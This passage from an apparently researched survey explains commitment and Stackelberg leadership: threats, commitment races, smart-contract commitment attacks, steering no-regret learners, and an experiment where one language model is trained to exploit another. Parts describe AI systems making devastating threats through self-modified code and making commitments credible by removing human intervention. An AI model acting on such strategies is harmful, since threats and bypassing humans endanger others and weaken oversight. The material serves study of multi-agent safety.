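If the partner commits to exactly half-and-half in Conitzer's game, the agent gets 0.5 from either reply, but the partner gets 2.5 if the agent plays Right and only 0.5 if it plays Left. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best reply that is worse for the leader. They proved that when the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the leader has a single optimal commitment, which is either pure or both mixed and unstable. If the follower's payoffs are random too, the pure optimal commitments are all stable.

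If a mixed commitment is the leader's only best one, the follower must be indifferent between at least two best replies to it. If the follower had just one best reply, the leader could shift its probabilities slightly in either direction without changing that reply. The leader's payoff is linear in these probabilities, so some small shift would raise its payoff or leave it the same, and the original mix would not be the only best one. The follower's best replies would give the leader the same payoff only by coincidence.

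Moving slightly away from the tie protects the partner against an agent that breaks ties the wrong way, but not against one that makes small mistakes. If the partner plays Down 51% of the time, an agent that mistakenly replies with Left loses only 0.02, while the partner's payoff drops from 2.49 to 0.49. To be safer, the partner can play Down more often, which increases the agent's loss from this mistake. If the partner plays Down with probability d, the agent loses 2d − 1 by playing Left. To make this loss at least m, the partner must set d to at least (1 + m)/2. At that minimum, its own payoff falls to 2.5 − m/2 and the agent's rises to 0.5 + m/2. At m = 1, the partner always plays Down, and the payoffs return to 2 for the partner and 1 for the agent.

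An agent that sometimes makes small errors is therefore harder to exploit with a mixed commitment than one that always best-responds, if the partner allows for the errors. Imprecise observation can also weaken a mixed commitment. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) found that the ideal mix can be far from the best choice when followers see only a limited number of the leader's actions.

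The commitment to insist in the yield-or-insist game has no such weakness, because it is pure and an agent that fails to yield loses 1. Leonardos and Melolidakis proved that in games without coincidental ties, a pure commitment that is optimal always forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's reply. The partner's best commitment can therefore give it a higher payoff than every equilibrium only if it is mixed, and by the result of Bulinski and colleagues, such a commitment will almost always be fragile.

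### When following is better than leading

The theorem compares leading with simultaneous play, so a leader may still do worse than a follower. It also requires that the leader can commit to a mix. The payoffs of each role vary widely:

| Game | Each player, simultaneous play | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield-or-insist (mixed equilibrium) | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Matching pennies, pure commitments only | 0 | −1 | 1 |
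| Price competition (example below) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 2 | 98.33 | 98.33 |

In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. As in rock-paper-scissors, a leader who has to commit to a single move loses every time, but a leader who can commit to an even mix is at no disadvantage.

Price competition favours the follower for a different reason. *Endogenous Price Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 2001) models two firms that sell similar products. A firm that charges p while its rival charges p′ sells 1 − p + ap′ units, where a is between 0 and 1. The row in the table applies the paper's formulas to two identical firms with no production costs and a = 0.9. If the firms choose simultaneously, each charges 0.91. A leader charges 1.22 because it knows that its rival will raise its price in response.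 The follower undercuts the leader by charging 1.05 and earns more than the leader does. Both firms earn more than in simultaneous play, while their customers pay higher prices.

When firms choose quantities instead of prices, the leader typically earns more than it would in simultaneous play, and the follower earns less. Von Stengel (2010) proved in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* that, in a broad class of symmetric games between two firms, the follower gets either more than the leader or less than it would in simultaneous play. If the partner leads in such a game, the agent is therefore either better off than the partner or worse off than if nobody had committed.

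In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers are equal, both receive that amount. Otherwise, both receive the lower number, with a bonus of 2 for the player who named it and a penalty of 2 for the other. Each player wants to name a number just below the other's, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. Leonardos and Melolidakis calculate that a partner who commits first should instead name 100, 99 or 97 with probability one third each. The agent then names 99, and both average 98.33, so they gain equally from the partner's commitment.

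### What a best-responding agent gives away

People usually judge an agent competent if it takes the highest payoff available in its situation, which means yielding once the partner has committed to insisting. The partner made that commitment because it expected the agent to reason this way. If the agent best-responds to every commitment, the partner can predict each reply and make the commitment that leads to the outcome it likes best.

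Getting better at best-responding does not help an agent whose partner knows its policy and can commit before play. In the yield-or-insist game, an agent that best-responds perfectly to such a partner gets 1, no more than an agent that always yields, while an agent that always insists gets 4. However, the agent that always insists gets 0 if the partner has committed to insisting without knowing the agent's policy.

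In Conitzer's game, the agent could get 1 instead of 0.5 if the partner knew that the agent would play Right only in reply to a full commitment to Down. This policy is a conditional threat, because to punish the partner for any other commitment, the agent would sometimes have to choose a reply that gives it a lower payoff.

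## What happens when commitments are threats and both sides want to go first?

A partner can make conditional threats too. It commits to a rule f that fixes its answer f(x) to each choice x the agent might make, rather than to a single strategy. The agent then picks the x that gives it the highest u(x, f(x)), and the partner designs f anticipating this choice. Game theorists call this a reverse Stackelberg commitment. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, note that it helps the leader because the leader can punish the follower for choosing the wrong strategy.

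In Conitzer's game, the partner's best plain commitment gave it 2.5 and left the agent with 0.5. Suppose the partner now moves after the agent and has committed in advance to play Down if the agent plays Left, and Up 99% of the time if the agent plays Right. The agent gets 0 from Left and 0.01 from Right, so it plays Right, and the partner gets 2.99. The agent could guarantee its security value of 0.5 by mixing Left and Right evenly, but only if the partner couldn't see which one it had played. Against a partner who can respond to each action separately, the agent can guarantee only what its best single action guarantees, which is 0 here.

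In the yield-or-insist game, a rule can't raise the partner's payoff, because a plain commitment to insist already earns it 4, the highest payoff in the table. But a rule can get both players to yield, which no plain commitment can do, since the agent insists if the partner simply commits to yielding. If the partner instead commits to copy the agent's move, the agent yields and both get 3.

### An empty threat that becomes effective

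*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes a game in which the agent has a coin and can keep it or hand it to the partner. The partner can then trigger a nuclear war that ruins both. If there is no war, whoever has the coin gets a payoff of 1 and the other gets 0.

The partner could threaten war unless it gets the coin, but once the agent has kept the coin, carrying out the threat would leave the partner worse off. The agent therefore ignores the threat, and the outcome is (0, 1). This is the game's subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning each player makes its best choice at every point, including points that play never reaches.

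Now suppose the partner can set up a device that starts the war automatically if the coin doesn't arrive. The agent hands over the coin, and the outcome moves to (1, 0). The partner gains 1 at the agent's expense by committing to a war that never happens.

The agent might try to protect itself by making its own commitment, but the partner's commitment can depend on that too. Landis and Schwartzbach call a commitment "absolute" if its maker can't revoke it and it can depend on other players' commitments. Their example is the letters of last resort, in which each new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose an enemy can read the letter and has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letter calls for retaliation. Ordering retaliation then brings on the attack it was meant to prevent, while forbidding it leaves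 Britain without a deterrent.

### The outcomes a first committer can induce

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach have an algorithm for finding every outcome that the first of two committers can bring about. It applies to games in which players take turns and see all earlier moves. It works backwards from the end of the game and records, for each position, the set of outcomes that the partner can induce from there:

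- **At an ending**, the set contains only that outcome.
- **Where the agent chooses between two branches**, the partner can induce an outcome in one branch only if it can also induce something worse for the agent in the other.
- **Where the partner chooses**, it can induce anything that it could induce in either branch. It can also induce any other ending below that point, as long as it can threaten the agent with something the agent likes even less.

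At the start of the game, the partner picks the outcome it likes best from the final set. In the coin game, the partner can induce either war or peace after the agent keeps the coin. War is worse for the agent than losing the coin, so the partner can induce the agent to hand it over. The partner can also let the agent keep the coin, but it can't induce war from the start of the game, because it has nothing worse to threaten the agent with. The final set therefore contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the partner picks (1, 0). The running time is proportional to the number of positions in the game times the number of endings.

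### Stackelberg resilience

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when the players can make absolute commitments one after another, in any order. The yield-or-insist game is not resilient, because whoever commits first gets 4 and the equilibrium where each player gets 2 disappears. Rock-paper-scissors is resilient, because either player can still decline to commit and guarantee an expected payoff of 0 by playing each move with equal probability.

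Resilience describes a game, not an agent, because its definition assumes that every player responds optimally. Rock-paper-scissors is resilient, but an agent that always plays Rock is as exploitable as possible. The yield-or-insist game is not resilient, yet an agent that always insists gets 4 with any partner who knows its policy and responds optimally.

Checking for resilience is hard in general. A commitment can rule out any combination of a player's later moves, so the number of possible commitments grows exponentially with the size of the game, and it grows again with each additional committer. With more than two players, checking whether a game is resilient to even one committer is NP-hard. The general problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder. With two players who see all earlier moves, running the algorithm twice is enough, once with each player as the first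 committer.

Landis and Schwartzbach also proved that if a game is resilient when some number of players can commit, it remains resilient when fewer can. So designers can't repair a vulnerable game by letting one more player commit last. But a player who commits before the attacker can sometimes block the attack by threatening to spoil the attacker's threat.

They then compared two escrow systems, which hold a buyer's money until a seller delivers. In the first, the seller publishes a digital fingerprint of the item, and both sides pay a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the system checks the item against the fingerprint, and a buyer who disputed wrongly loses the deposit. Suppose the item is worth 10 to the buyer, the price is 6 and the deposit is 3. The buyer gains 4 from an honest trade. The seller can commit to sending the wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing a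 correct delivery. The buyer gains 10 − 6 − 3 = 1 by giving in and 0 if the trade fails, so the buyer gives in and loses the deposit.

The seller gains nothing from the attack, because it receives the same amount after an honest trade. It works only because Landis and Schwartzbach assume that a player who is otherwise indifferent prefers to leave the other worse off. So a game can fail the resilience test because a partner can harm the agent, even if the partner can't profit from it.

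The second system sends contested disputes to an outside arbiter who sometimes makes mistakes. A seller who forces a false dispute might lose it, so the attack could cost them money. The buyer would also rather face the threatened outcome than give in. This system does the same job as the first, but it is resilient.

### Attacks with smart contracts

Both escrow systems are designed as smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain such as Ethereum. Anyone can read a smart contract, and its creator can't change it after deploying it. Players can therefore use their own smart contracts to make absolute commitments.

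*Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes an attack on the auctions in which Ethereum users bid to have their transactions processed. One user's contract secures that user a place for almost nothing and forces the others into a lottery for the remaining places. All the users benefit, but the miners who process the transactions lose income.

A second attack makes customers pay more. In *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2024) model sellers along a path. A customer values the item at 1 from the first seller, but only at a fraction d from the second because of the delay. Without commitments, the first seller can charge no more than 1 − d. With commitments, it can threaten to undercut any seller who refuses to commit to an even higher price, and then charge the full 1. Landis and Schwartzbach did not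 think this attack was feasible in 2024, partly because blockchains supported too few kinds of instruction.

### Commitments to pay

A partner can also commit to paying the agent. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies leaders who commit to a strategy together with payments that depend on the outcome. If the leader's action is fixed, getting the follower to take a particular action requires paying it the difference between its payoff from its best alternative and its payoff from that action. The best combination of strategy and payments is easy to compute with two players but NP-hard with three.

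Such payments can help both sides in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Without commitments, both defect. If the partner commits to cooperating and to paying the agent slightly more than 1 if it cooperates too, the agent cooperates. The partner then gets almost 2 and the agent slightly more than 4.

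An agent that receives a payment can still end up worse off. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, the leader combines a payment with a mixed strategy, which raises the leader's payoff from 0 to 1/3 and lowers the follower's from 2 to 2/3.

Players can also negotiate commitments with each other. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) develops ways for AI agents built on language models to agree on binding contracts. Ordinary promises from such agents have little credibility because people can start and stop the agents at will, and the agents may have no lasting reputation to protect.

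### Commitment races

All of these calculations take the order of commitments as given. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) assumes that the attacker commits first and leaves open what happens when everyone can commit. If committing first is an advantage, both sides will want to do it.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that a race to commit to threats first can end in disaster when agents choose purely by expected consequences, without caring how their current options came about. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards, because they make threats when they expect the other side to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves. An agent loses the race when it learns of the other side's commitment before making its own, whichever commitment came earlier in time. It therefore has a reason to commit before it learns or thinks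 very much.

In the yield-or-insist game, the option to commit first can leave both sides worse off. Suppose each side can either commit to insisting before it knows what the other has done, or wait. If only one commits, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both commit, both get 0. If both wait, they play the mixed equilibrium and get 2 each. When the other side commits with probability c, the expected payoff is 4(1 − c) from committing and 2 − c from waiting, so committing is better whenever c is below two-thirds. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side commits two-thirds of the time, so both commit and get 0 in four games out of nine. Each side averages 1.33, less than the 2 it would get if neither could commit.

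Kokotajlo argues that the race to commit first pushes even intelligent agents to commit before they have thought enough to foresee the clash and choose more sensible commitments. In one of the post's examples, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they use slightly different definitions of a fair split. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war.

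Kokotajlo argues that AI systems might make devastating threats even though people rarely do. He reasons that an AI could commit by altering its own code, which would make its threats more credible, and that concern for reputation might restrain it less than it restrains people. He doesn't claim to be certain that commitment races will be a big problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that some commitments may be credible only if humans can't intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate decisions to AI agents.

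### Refusing to give in

An agent that gives in to threats gives its partner a reason to make them, so the agent could refuse to give in. In the yield-or-insist game, suppose the partner knows that the agent will copy whichever move the partner commits to. The partner then gets 3 from yielding and 0 from insisting, so it yields and both get 3. But if the partner has already committed to insisting, the agent gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by yielding.

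Defenders of this approach have proposed a cheaper version, in which the agent gives in just rarely enough to make the threat unprofitable. A partner who insists gets 4 if the agent yields. If the agent yields slightly less than three-quarters of the time, the partner expects less than the 3 it would get from yielding. All three policies below answer a commitment to yield by yielding:

| Agent's reply to a commitment to insist | Partner's payoff from insisting | Agent's payoff if the partner insists |
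|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 4 | 1 |
| Yields 74% of the time | 2.96 | 0.74 |
| Never yields | 0 | 0 |

Whether an agent gains by refusing to give in depends on what share of its partners respond to its policy. Suppose some partners know the policy and respond to it, while the rest insist regardless. An agent that always gives in gets a payoff of 1 with every partner. Never giving in does better on average than always giving in if more than a third of partners are responsive, and giving in 74% of the time does better if more than about 12% are. Defenders add that these policies remove the reason to race to commit first, because the agent's reply doesn't depend on when the partner committed.

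Giving in 74% of the time loses less than never giving in, but it is also a weaker deterrent. If the partner can't tell which policy it faces, and some agents always give in while the rest do so 74% of the time, the partner does better by insisting when more than about 4% of agents always give in. If the rest never give in, that share has to exceed 75%.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) questions whether partners will respond to the agent's policy at all. Under the post's "Fair Policy", an agent commits to a fair demand and rejects other demands in proportion to how unfair they are. The policy works if nearly everyone adopts it, or if the partner chooses its own policy as a best response to the agent's. But to avoid being exploited, the agent refuses to let its policy depend on the partner's, and the partner may refuse for the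 same reason.

Some hope that advanced AI systems will be "updateless", meaning they follow the policy they would have chosen before learning what the other side demands. DiGiovanni replies that two updateless agents would be playing a game of Chicken in which both choose at once. Each has reason to insist if it expects the other to yield, and both may expect this. DiGiovanni still thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because aggressive demands are riskier than fair ones.

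DiGiovanni also examines a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for agents that disagree about what is fair. Each side makes a series of counteroffers that are progressively worse for both, such as 100 each, then 98 and 99, then 96 and 98, until the two series meet. Neither side gains by starting with a greedier demand, and both avoid a fight. But a side that expects the other to back down anyway may refuse to take part. If both know that the procedure will prevent a costly conflict, the other side can demand more without risking that conflict.

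*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed that a superintelligent AI could resist such pressure by committing before it simulates the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

### Telling threats from ordinary offers

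An agent that refuses threats needs a way to recognise them. Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, argues that every threat has an underlying "if" and aims to change the conditions under which someone decides. An offer of payment also fits this description, so the agent must also look at the consequences.

One test for a threat is whether the partner would want to carry out the consequence once the agent has refused. A lender would want to repossess a house after missed payments because that recovers its money, so a borrower who ignores the warning as a "threat" will lose the house. In the coin game, the partner would not want to start the war. But a partner who has promised a payment might also prefer not to pay when the time comes, so the agent also needs the earlier test for exploitation, which is whether the commitment leaves it worse off than simultaneous play would.

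Conitzer's game shows why the agent needs both tests. A partner who commits to Down would rather play Up, so under the first test alone this commitment would count as a threat. If the agent refused to go along and played Left, both would get 0. But going along leaves the agent no worse off than simultaneous play. A commitment to an even mix of Up and Down halves the agent's payoff, so it fails both tests.

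To apply these tests, the agent must know the partner's payoffs and what would have happened without the commitment. The yield-or-insist game has three equilibria that give the agent different payoffs, so the two sides can reasonably disagree about whether a commitment has made the agent worse off. A partner can also disguise a threat by sending a representative with no authority to change the terms, so that refusing seems pointless.

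*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) instead aims to limit the damage when someone carries out a threat. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless it leaves a market. The owner can instruct an AI agent to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the rival spending it on the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is just as likely to succeed, so the rival can still extract as much as before, but the owner loses nothing if the agent refuses and the rival burns the money.

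Oesterheld and colleagues tested this on language models in 101 scenarios, comparing how often a model gave in to ordinary threats and to equally costly threats to burn money. Fine-tuning the model brought the two rates much closer together than giving it instructions did. So did a three-step procedure in which the model detected a threat to burn money, translated it into an ordinary threat and answered that threat without seeing the original. This procedure had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. For the method to work in practice, the rival must also believe that the agent cares about the burned money.

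## Can a partner get the first mover's advantage from an agent that learns?

The commitments discussed so far had to be irrevocable, and the agent had to see them before it acted. When the game is repeated, the partner may not need to meet either condition. Suppose the two play the yield-or-insist game many times, and the agent keeps adjusting toward whichever action has worked best. The partner insists in every round but doesn't announce this and could stop at any time. The agent soon finds that insisting earns it 0 and yielding earns it 1, so it yields. From then on the partner gets 4 a round and the agent gets 1, just as if the partner had publicly committed.

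Littman and Stone, in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (2001), pointed out that a player who best-responds assumes that its behaviour has no effect on its opponent. They tested two strategies that drop this assumption. Bully always plays the action that gives it the highest payoff if the opponent best-responds. Godfather cooperates as long as the opponent does and punishes it otherwise. The opponents were Q-learners, programs that estimate from experience how much each action is worth.

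Slides from AT&T Labs-Research give scores for a version of Chicken in which a player gets 3.5 for insisting while the other yields, and each gets 3 if both yield. Against Q-learners, Bully averaged 3.4 and Godfather averaged 2.8 or 2.9, close to the payoff from mutual yielding. Q-learners playing each other averaged between 2.4 and 2.9. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, Bully got only 1.2, because its best fixed action is to defect and the learners defected too. Godfather got 2.9 against a learner that took the previous round into account, but only 1.4 against one that didn't.

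### Regret

Later work replaced Q-learners with whole classes of learning algorithms, defined by how much they regret. Let a_t be the agent's action in round t and y_t the partner's. The agent's regret after T rounds is

regret = max over a of [Σ u(a, y_t)] − Σ u(a_t, y_t)

An agent's regret over T rounds is the difference between what the best single action, played every round, would have earned against the partner's actual moves and what the agent earned. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round approaches 0 as T grows, whatever the partner does.

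*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a simple no-regret algorithm called exponential weights, or multiplicative weights. Each action has a weight that grows with the payoff it would have earned so far, and the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and h, a suitable growth rate keeps the average regret over T rounds below 2h√(ln k / T). For 10,000 rounds of the yield-or-insist game, this bound is about 0.067 a round.

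If the partner always insists, each round in which the agent also insists adds exactly 1 to the agent's regret. The regret bound, which is meant to protect the agent, therefore allows at most about 670 such rounds on average. The agent has to yield in the rest, and the partner gets at least 3.73 a round.

An agent that yields in all 10,000 rounds has zero regret, even though it gets only its security value of 1. Regret is calculated with the partner's moves held fixed, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the partner would have backed down if the agent had kept insisting. A learning rule can therefore meet its regret guarantee and still be exploitable under the partner-leads benchmark.

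### Teaching the agent to follow

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that in nearly every two-player game, a partner facing any no-regret learner can get an average payoff as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value, given enough rounds. The main condition is that the learner has no action it could replace with a mix of its other actions without ever doing worse.

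The partner starts from its best commitment and shifts the probabilities slightly, so that the reply it wants becomes strictly best for the agent by some margin m. It then plays this mix in every round. Each time the agent gives a different reply, the agent's regret rises by at least m on average. Total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the share of rounds in which the agent gives a different reply must shrink toward zero.

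In Conitzer's game, the partner's best commitment was to play Down half the time, which gave it an average payoff of 2.5 if the agent replied with Right. Suppose the agent uses exponential weights and they play 10,000 rounds. If the partner plays Down 51% of the time, Right earns the agent only 0.02 more per round than Left, and the regret bound allows the agent to play Left in more than 80% of rounds. The partner does better to play Down about 63% of the time, which guarantees it an average of at least 2.24 a round. Over a million rounds, it can reduce that share to 54% and guarantee itself at least 2.42.

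The partner's shortfall from 2.5 thus falls only to about a third when there are a hundred times as many rounds. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proved that this rate is essentially the best a partner can rely on if it knows only how fast the learner's regret grows. An agent in a short interaction may therefore lose much less than the Stackelberg calculation suggests.

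Repetition also gives the partner a reason to stick to its strategy. In any single round of Conitzer's game, the partner would gain 1 by switching from Down to Up, but if it played Up too often, the agent would go back to playing Left.

### Where regret does protect the agent

Deng and colleagues proved that in a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number, the partner can't average more than V against a no-regret agent in the long run. Such an agent earns nearly as much as it would from the best fixed reply to how often the partner plays each action over the whole interaction, and that reply holds the partner to V or less. V is also the value of the game, so committing first gives the partner no lasting advantage.

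The partner can still gain something before the average settles. In matching pennies, suppose the agent wins 1 when the coins match and loses 1 when they differ, and the partner alternates heads and tails. After each heads, the agent leans slightly towards heads, and the partner plays tails. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) shows that in many zero-sum games, a partner can use this lag to gain an amount proportional to ηT over T rounds, where η is the learner's step size, or how strongly it reacts to each round. In matching pennies with η = 0.01, the partner wins about 0.005 a round.

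A smaller step size η reduces this loss, but the agent then takes longer to abandon bad actions. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) constructs partner strategies that force the agent's regret over T rounds to be at least the larger of C₁/η and C₂ηT, where C₁ and C₂ depend on the game. If the agent chooses η to balance the two, its total loss is proportional to √T, so its loss per round approaches zero as T grows.

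### Getting more than a leader could

Outside constant-sum games, the partner can sometimes beat its Stackelberg value by changing its play over time. This works against mean-based learners, which rely on each action's total record. Let S_t(a) be what action a would have earned in all rounds before t. A learner is mean-based if, whenever

S_t(b) − S_t(a) > γT for some other action b,

it plays a with probability at most γ, where γ approaches 0 as T grows. Exponential weights and many other standard algorithms fit this description.

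Deng and colleagues use the following game, here with one of the agent's payoffs set to 0.1. The partner's payoff comes first:

| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Mid | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner plays Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Partner plays Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The partner would like to play Down against Right, but the agent's best reply to Down is Mid, and the partner then loses 2. If the partner commits to Down more than half the time, the agent plays Mid. If it commits to Down half the time or less, the partner averages at most 0 whatever the agent replies. The partner's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

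Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the partner plays Up for the first 500 and Down for the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the agent always plays the action with the best record. The last column shows what each action would have earned by the end of each stage:

| Rounds | Partner | Agent | Partner earns | Agent earns | Record of Left, Mid, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 0 | 50 | 50, −500, 0 |
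| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0 | −50 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | 900 | 0 | −450, 0, 0 |

During the first half, the partner earns nothing, but its play leaves Mid with large losses. When the partner switches to Down, Mid immediately becomes the agent's best reply, but it takes another 500 rounds to make up those losses. Left loses its small lead after 50 rounds, and the agent moves to Right, as the partner wanted. The partner averages 0.9 a round, and could get close to 1 if the payoff of 0.1 were smaller.

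The partner plays Up and Down equally often, as in its best one-off commitment. If it mixed them at random against an agent that always played Right, it would get −2 from each Up and 2 from each Down. By playing all the Ups first, it teaches the agent to play Left during the Ups, then gets 2 when the agent plays Right during the Downs.

The agent's regret, the usual measure of its performance, is 0, because it earned 0 in total and would also have earned 0 by playing Mid or Right in every round. Yet it could have earned 1 a round for the last 450 rounds by playing Mid.

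Sellers could use the same trick on buyers. Hartline describes a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues about a seller who repeatedly sells to a buyer that uses a mean-based algorithm. By varying the terms over time, the seller can take essentially all the gains from trade, more than the best fixed price would earn.

### Swap regret

A stricter measure does register the agent's mistake. Swap regret lets the comparison replace each of the agent's actions with a different one:

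swap regret = max over π of Σ [u(π(a_t), y_t) − u(a_t, y_t)]

where π is any rule that assigns a replacement to each action. In the example, replacing Right with Mid and leaving Left alone would have earned the agent 450 more, so its swap regret is 0.45 a round. An agent with low swap regret would have noticed that Mid was doing better than Right in the rounds where it played Right, and it would have switched soon after round 550.

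Deng and colleagues proved that a partner can't average more than V in the long run against a no-swap-regret learner. To see why, we can group the rounds by the agent's action. Within each group, the partner played some average mix, and because swap regret is low, the agent's action must be nearly a best response to that mix. V is the most the partner can get from any mix when the agent plays a best response to it, so the partner can't average much more than V in any group or over all the rounds.

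If the agent has only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning is enough. The only replacement rules are to always play one action, to always play the other, or to swap them, and the regret for swapping is the sum of the regrets for the other two rules. So in Conitzer's game, the partner can't average more than 2.5 a round in the long run against a no-regret agent, whatever sequence of moves it plays.

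Hartline shows that a partner's average payoff is at most V + Cr, where r is the agent's average swap regret and C depends on the game. The partner may still average well above V for a long time, until r is small enough. In one of Hartline's examples, V is 0, but the partner gets 1 whenever the agent makes a mistake that lowers the agent's own payoff by only ε. If ε is 0.01 and the agent's swap regret is 0.005 a round, the agent can make this mistake in half the rounds, so the partner can average 0.5.

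Any agent designer can get this protection, because known methods can turn any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret algorithm. But it doesn't stop the partner from leading. In the yield-or-insist game, where V is 4, a no-swap-regret agent still learns to yield for a payoff of 1.

### What the partner has to compute and know

A partner that plays the same strategy every round can find the best one by solving linear programs. Finding the best sequence of moves against a mean-based learner is much harder. Assos and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum against a learner that always plays the action that would have done best so far.

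*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended this kind of result to a broad class of mean-based learners, including exponential weights. Even a partner that may randomise in every round can't always get within a fixed amount per round of the payoff from the best sequence of pure actions. These are worst-case results for games whose number of actions grows with the number of rounds, so they don't protect an agent in a game as small as the one above, where a partner can find a profitable sequence by hand.

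A partner who doesn't know the learner's payoffs may be unable to get its Stackelberg value. Zhang and colleagues constructed two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the partner uses, some no-regret learner can keep the partner's payoff below its Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round in one of the two games. The learner can hide its preferences because a no-regret guarantee allows some moves that lower its own payoff.

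The partner is more likely to get the advantage if it knows how the agent learns. Zhang and colleagues give a method for use against an agent that has two actions and always shifts towards the one that would have had the higher payoff in the last round. The partner tries different mixes of its own actions and watches which way the agent shifts, to narrow down the mix that makes the agent indifferent between its two actions. For another common family of algorithms with known step sizes, the partner can play each of its actions in turn and infer the agent's payoffs from the size of its adjustments. In both cases, the partner then commits to a strategy that leaves a margin for errors in its estimates.

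A partner has more trouble learning how an agent with a long memory will respond. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) describes games in which a partner can find its best commitment quickly against any no-swap-regret learner, but needs exponentially many rounds against a certain mean-based one. To see how the mean-based agent would reply to a new action, the partner must play that action until it outweighs the earlier history. Each test adds to that history, so the next one takes longer. The no-swap-regret learner, which is harder to manipulate beyond V, can therefore be easier to lead to V. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) also cites work showing that the partner may be unable to approach V if the learner is noisy or acts strategically.

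With several learners, even a partner who knows everyone's payoffs is no longer guaranteed its Stackelberg value. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives a counterexample in which two learners each get 1 if they coordinate on either of two outcomes, while the partner gets 1 from one outcome and 0 from the other. The learners can settle on the outcome that pays the partner 0 and have no regret. In another example, two learners cycle through three outcomes and the partner averages −1/3 a round, although its Stackelberg value is 0 even on pessimistic assumptions. D'Andrea proves a weaker guarantee for learners with low internal regret, a close relative of swap regret. The partner can get what it would receive if the learners responded to its commitment with the correlated equilibrium that is worst for the partner.

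### Leading language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model can lead another. Both were copies of Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model with 2 billion parameters, and they played 20-round games by producing a single letter for each move. The learner updated its weights after every game to increase its own reward. Its partner, called a shaper, saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after every five games, so its training rewarded it for changing the learner in ways that increased the shaper's reward in later games.

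After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average payoffs per round:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this version of Chicken, a player who insists while the other yields gets 3, the one who yields gets 1, and both lose 5 if they both insist. Two ordinary learners always ended up in one of the two pure equilibria, and either player could be the one who insisted. The shaper stopped yielding early in training and reached its preferred equilibrium every time, so its payoff almost exactly matched the Stackelberg value of 3. A leader can also help its follower, as in the stag hunt, where both players do best if they both choose the riskier action.

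In the other two results, the partner gained far more than a leader could get from a no-regret agent. The learner could have guaranteed itself a payoff of 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma by always defecting, and 0 in matching pennies by tossing a fair coin. It had learned neither strategy, so its regret was large. The theorems that cap a partner's gain don't apply to a model that learns this way.

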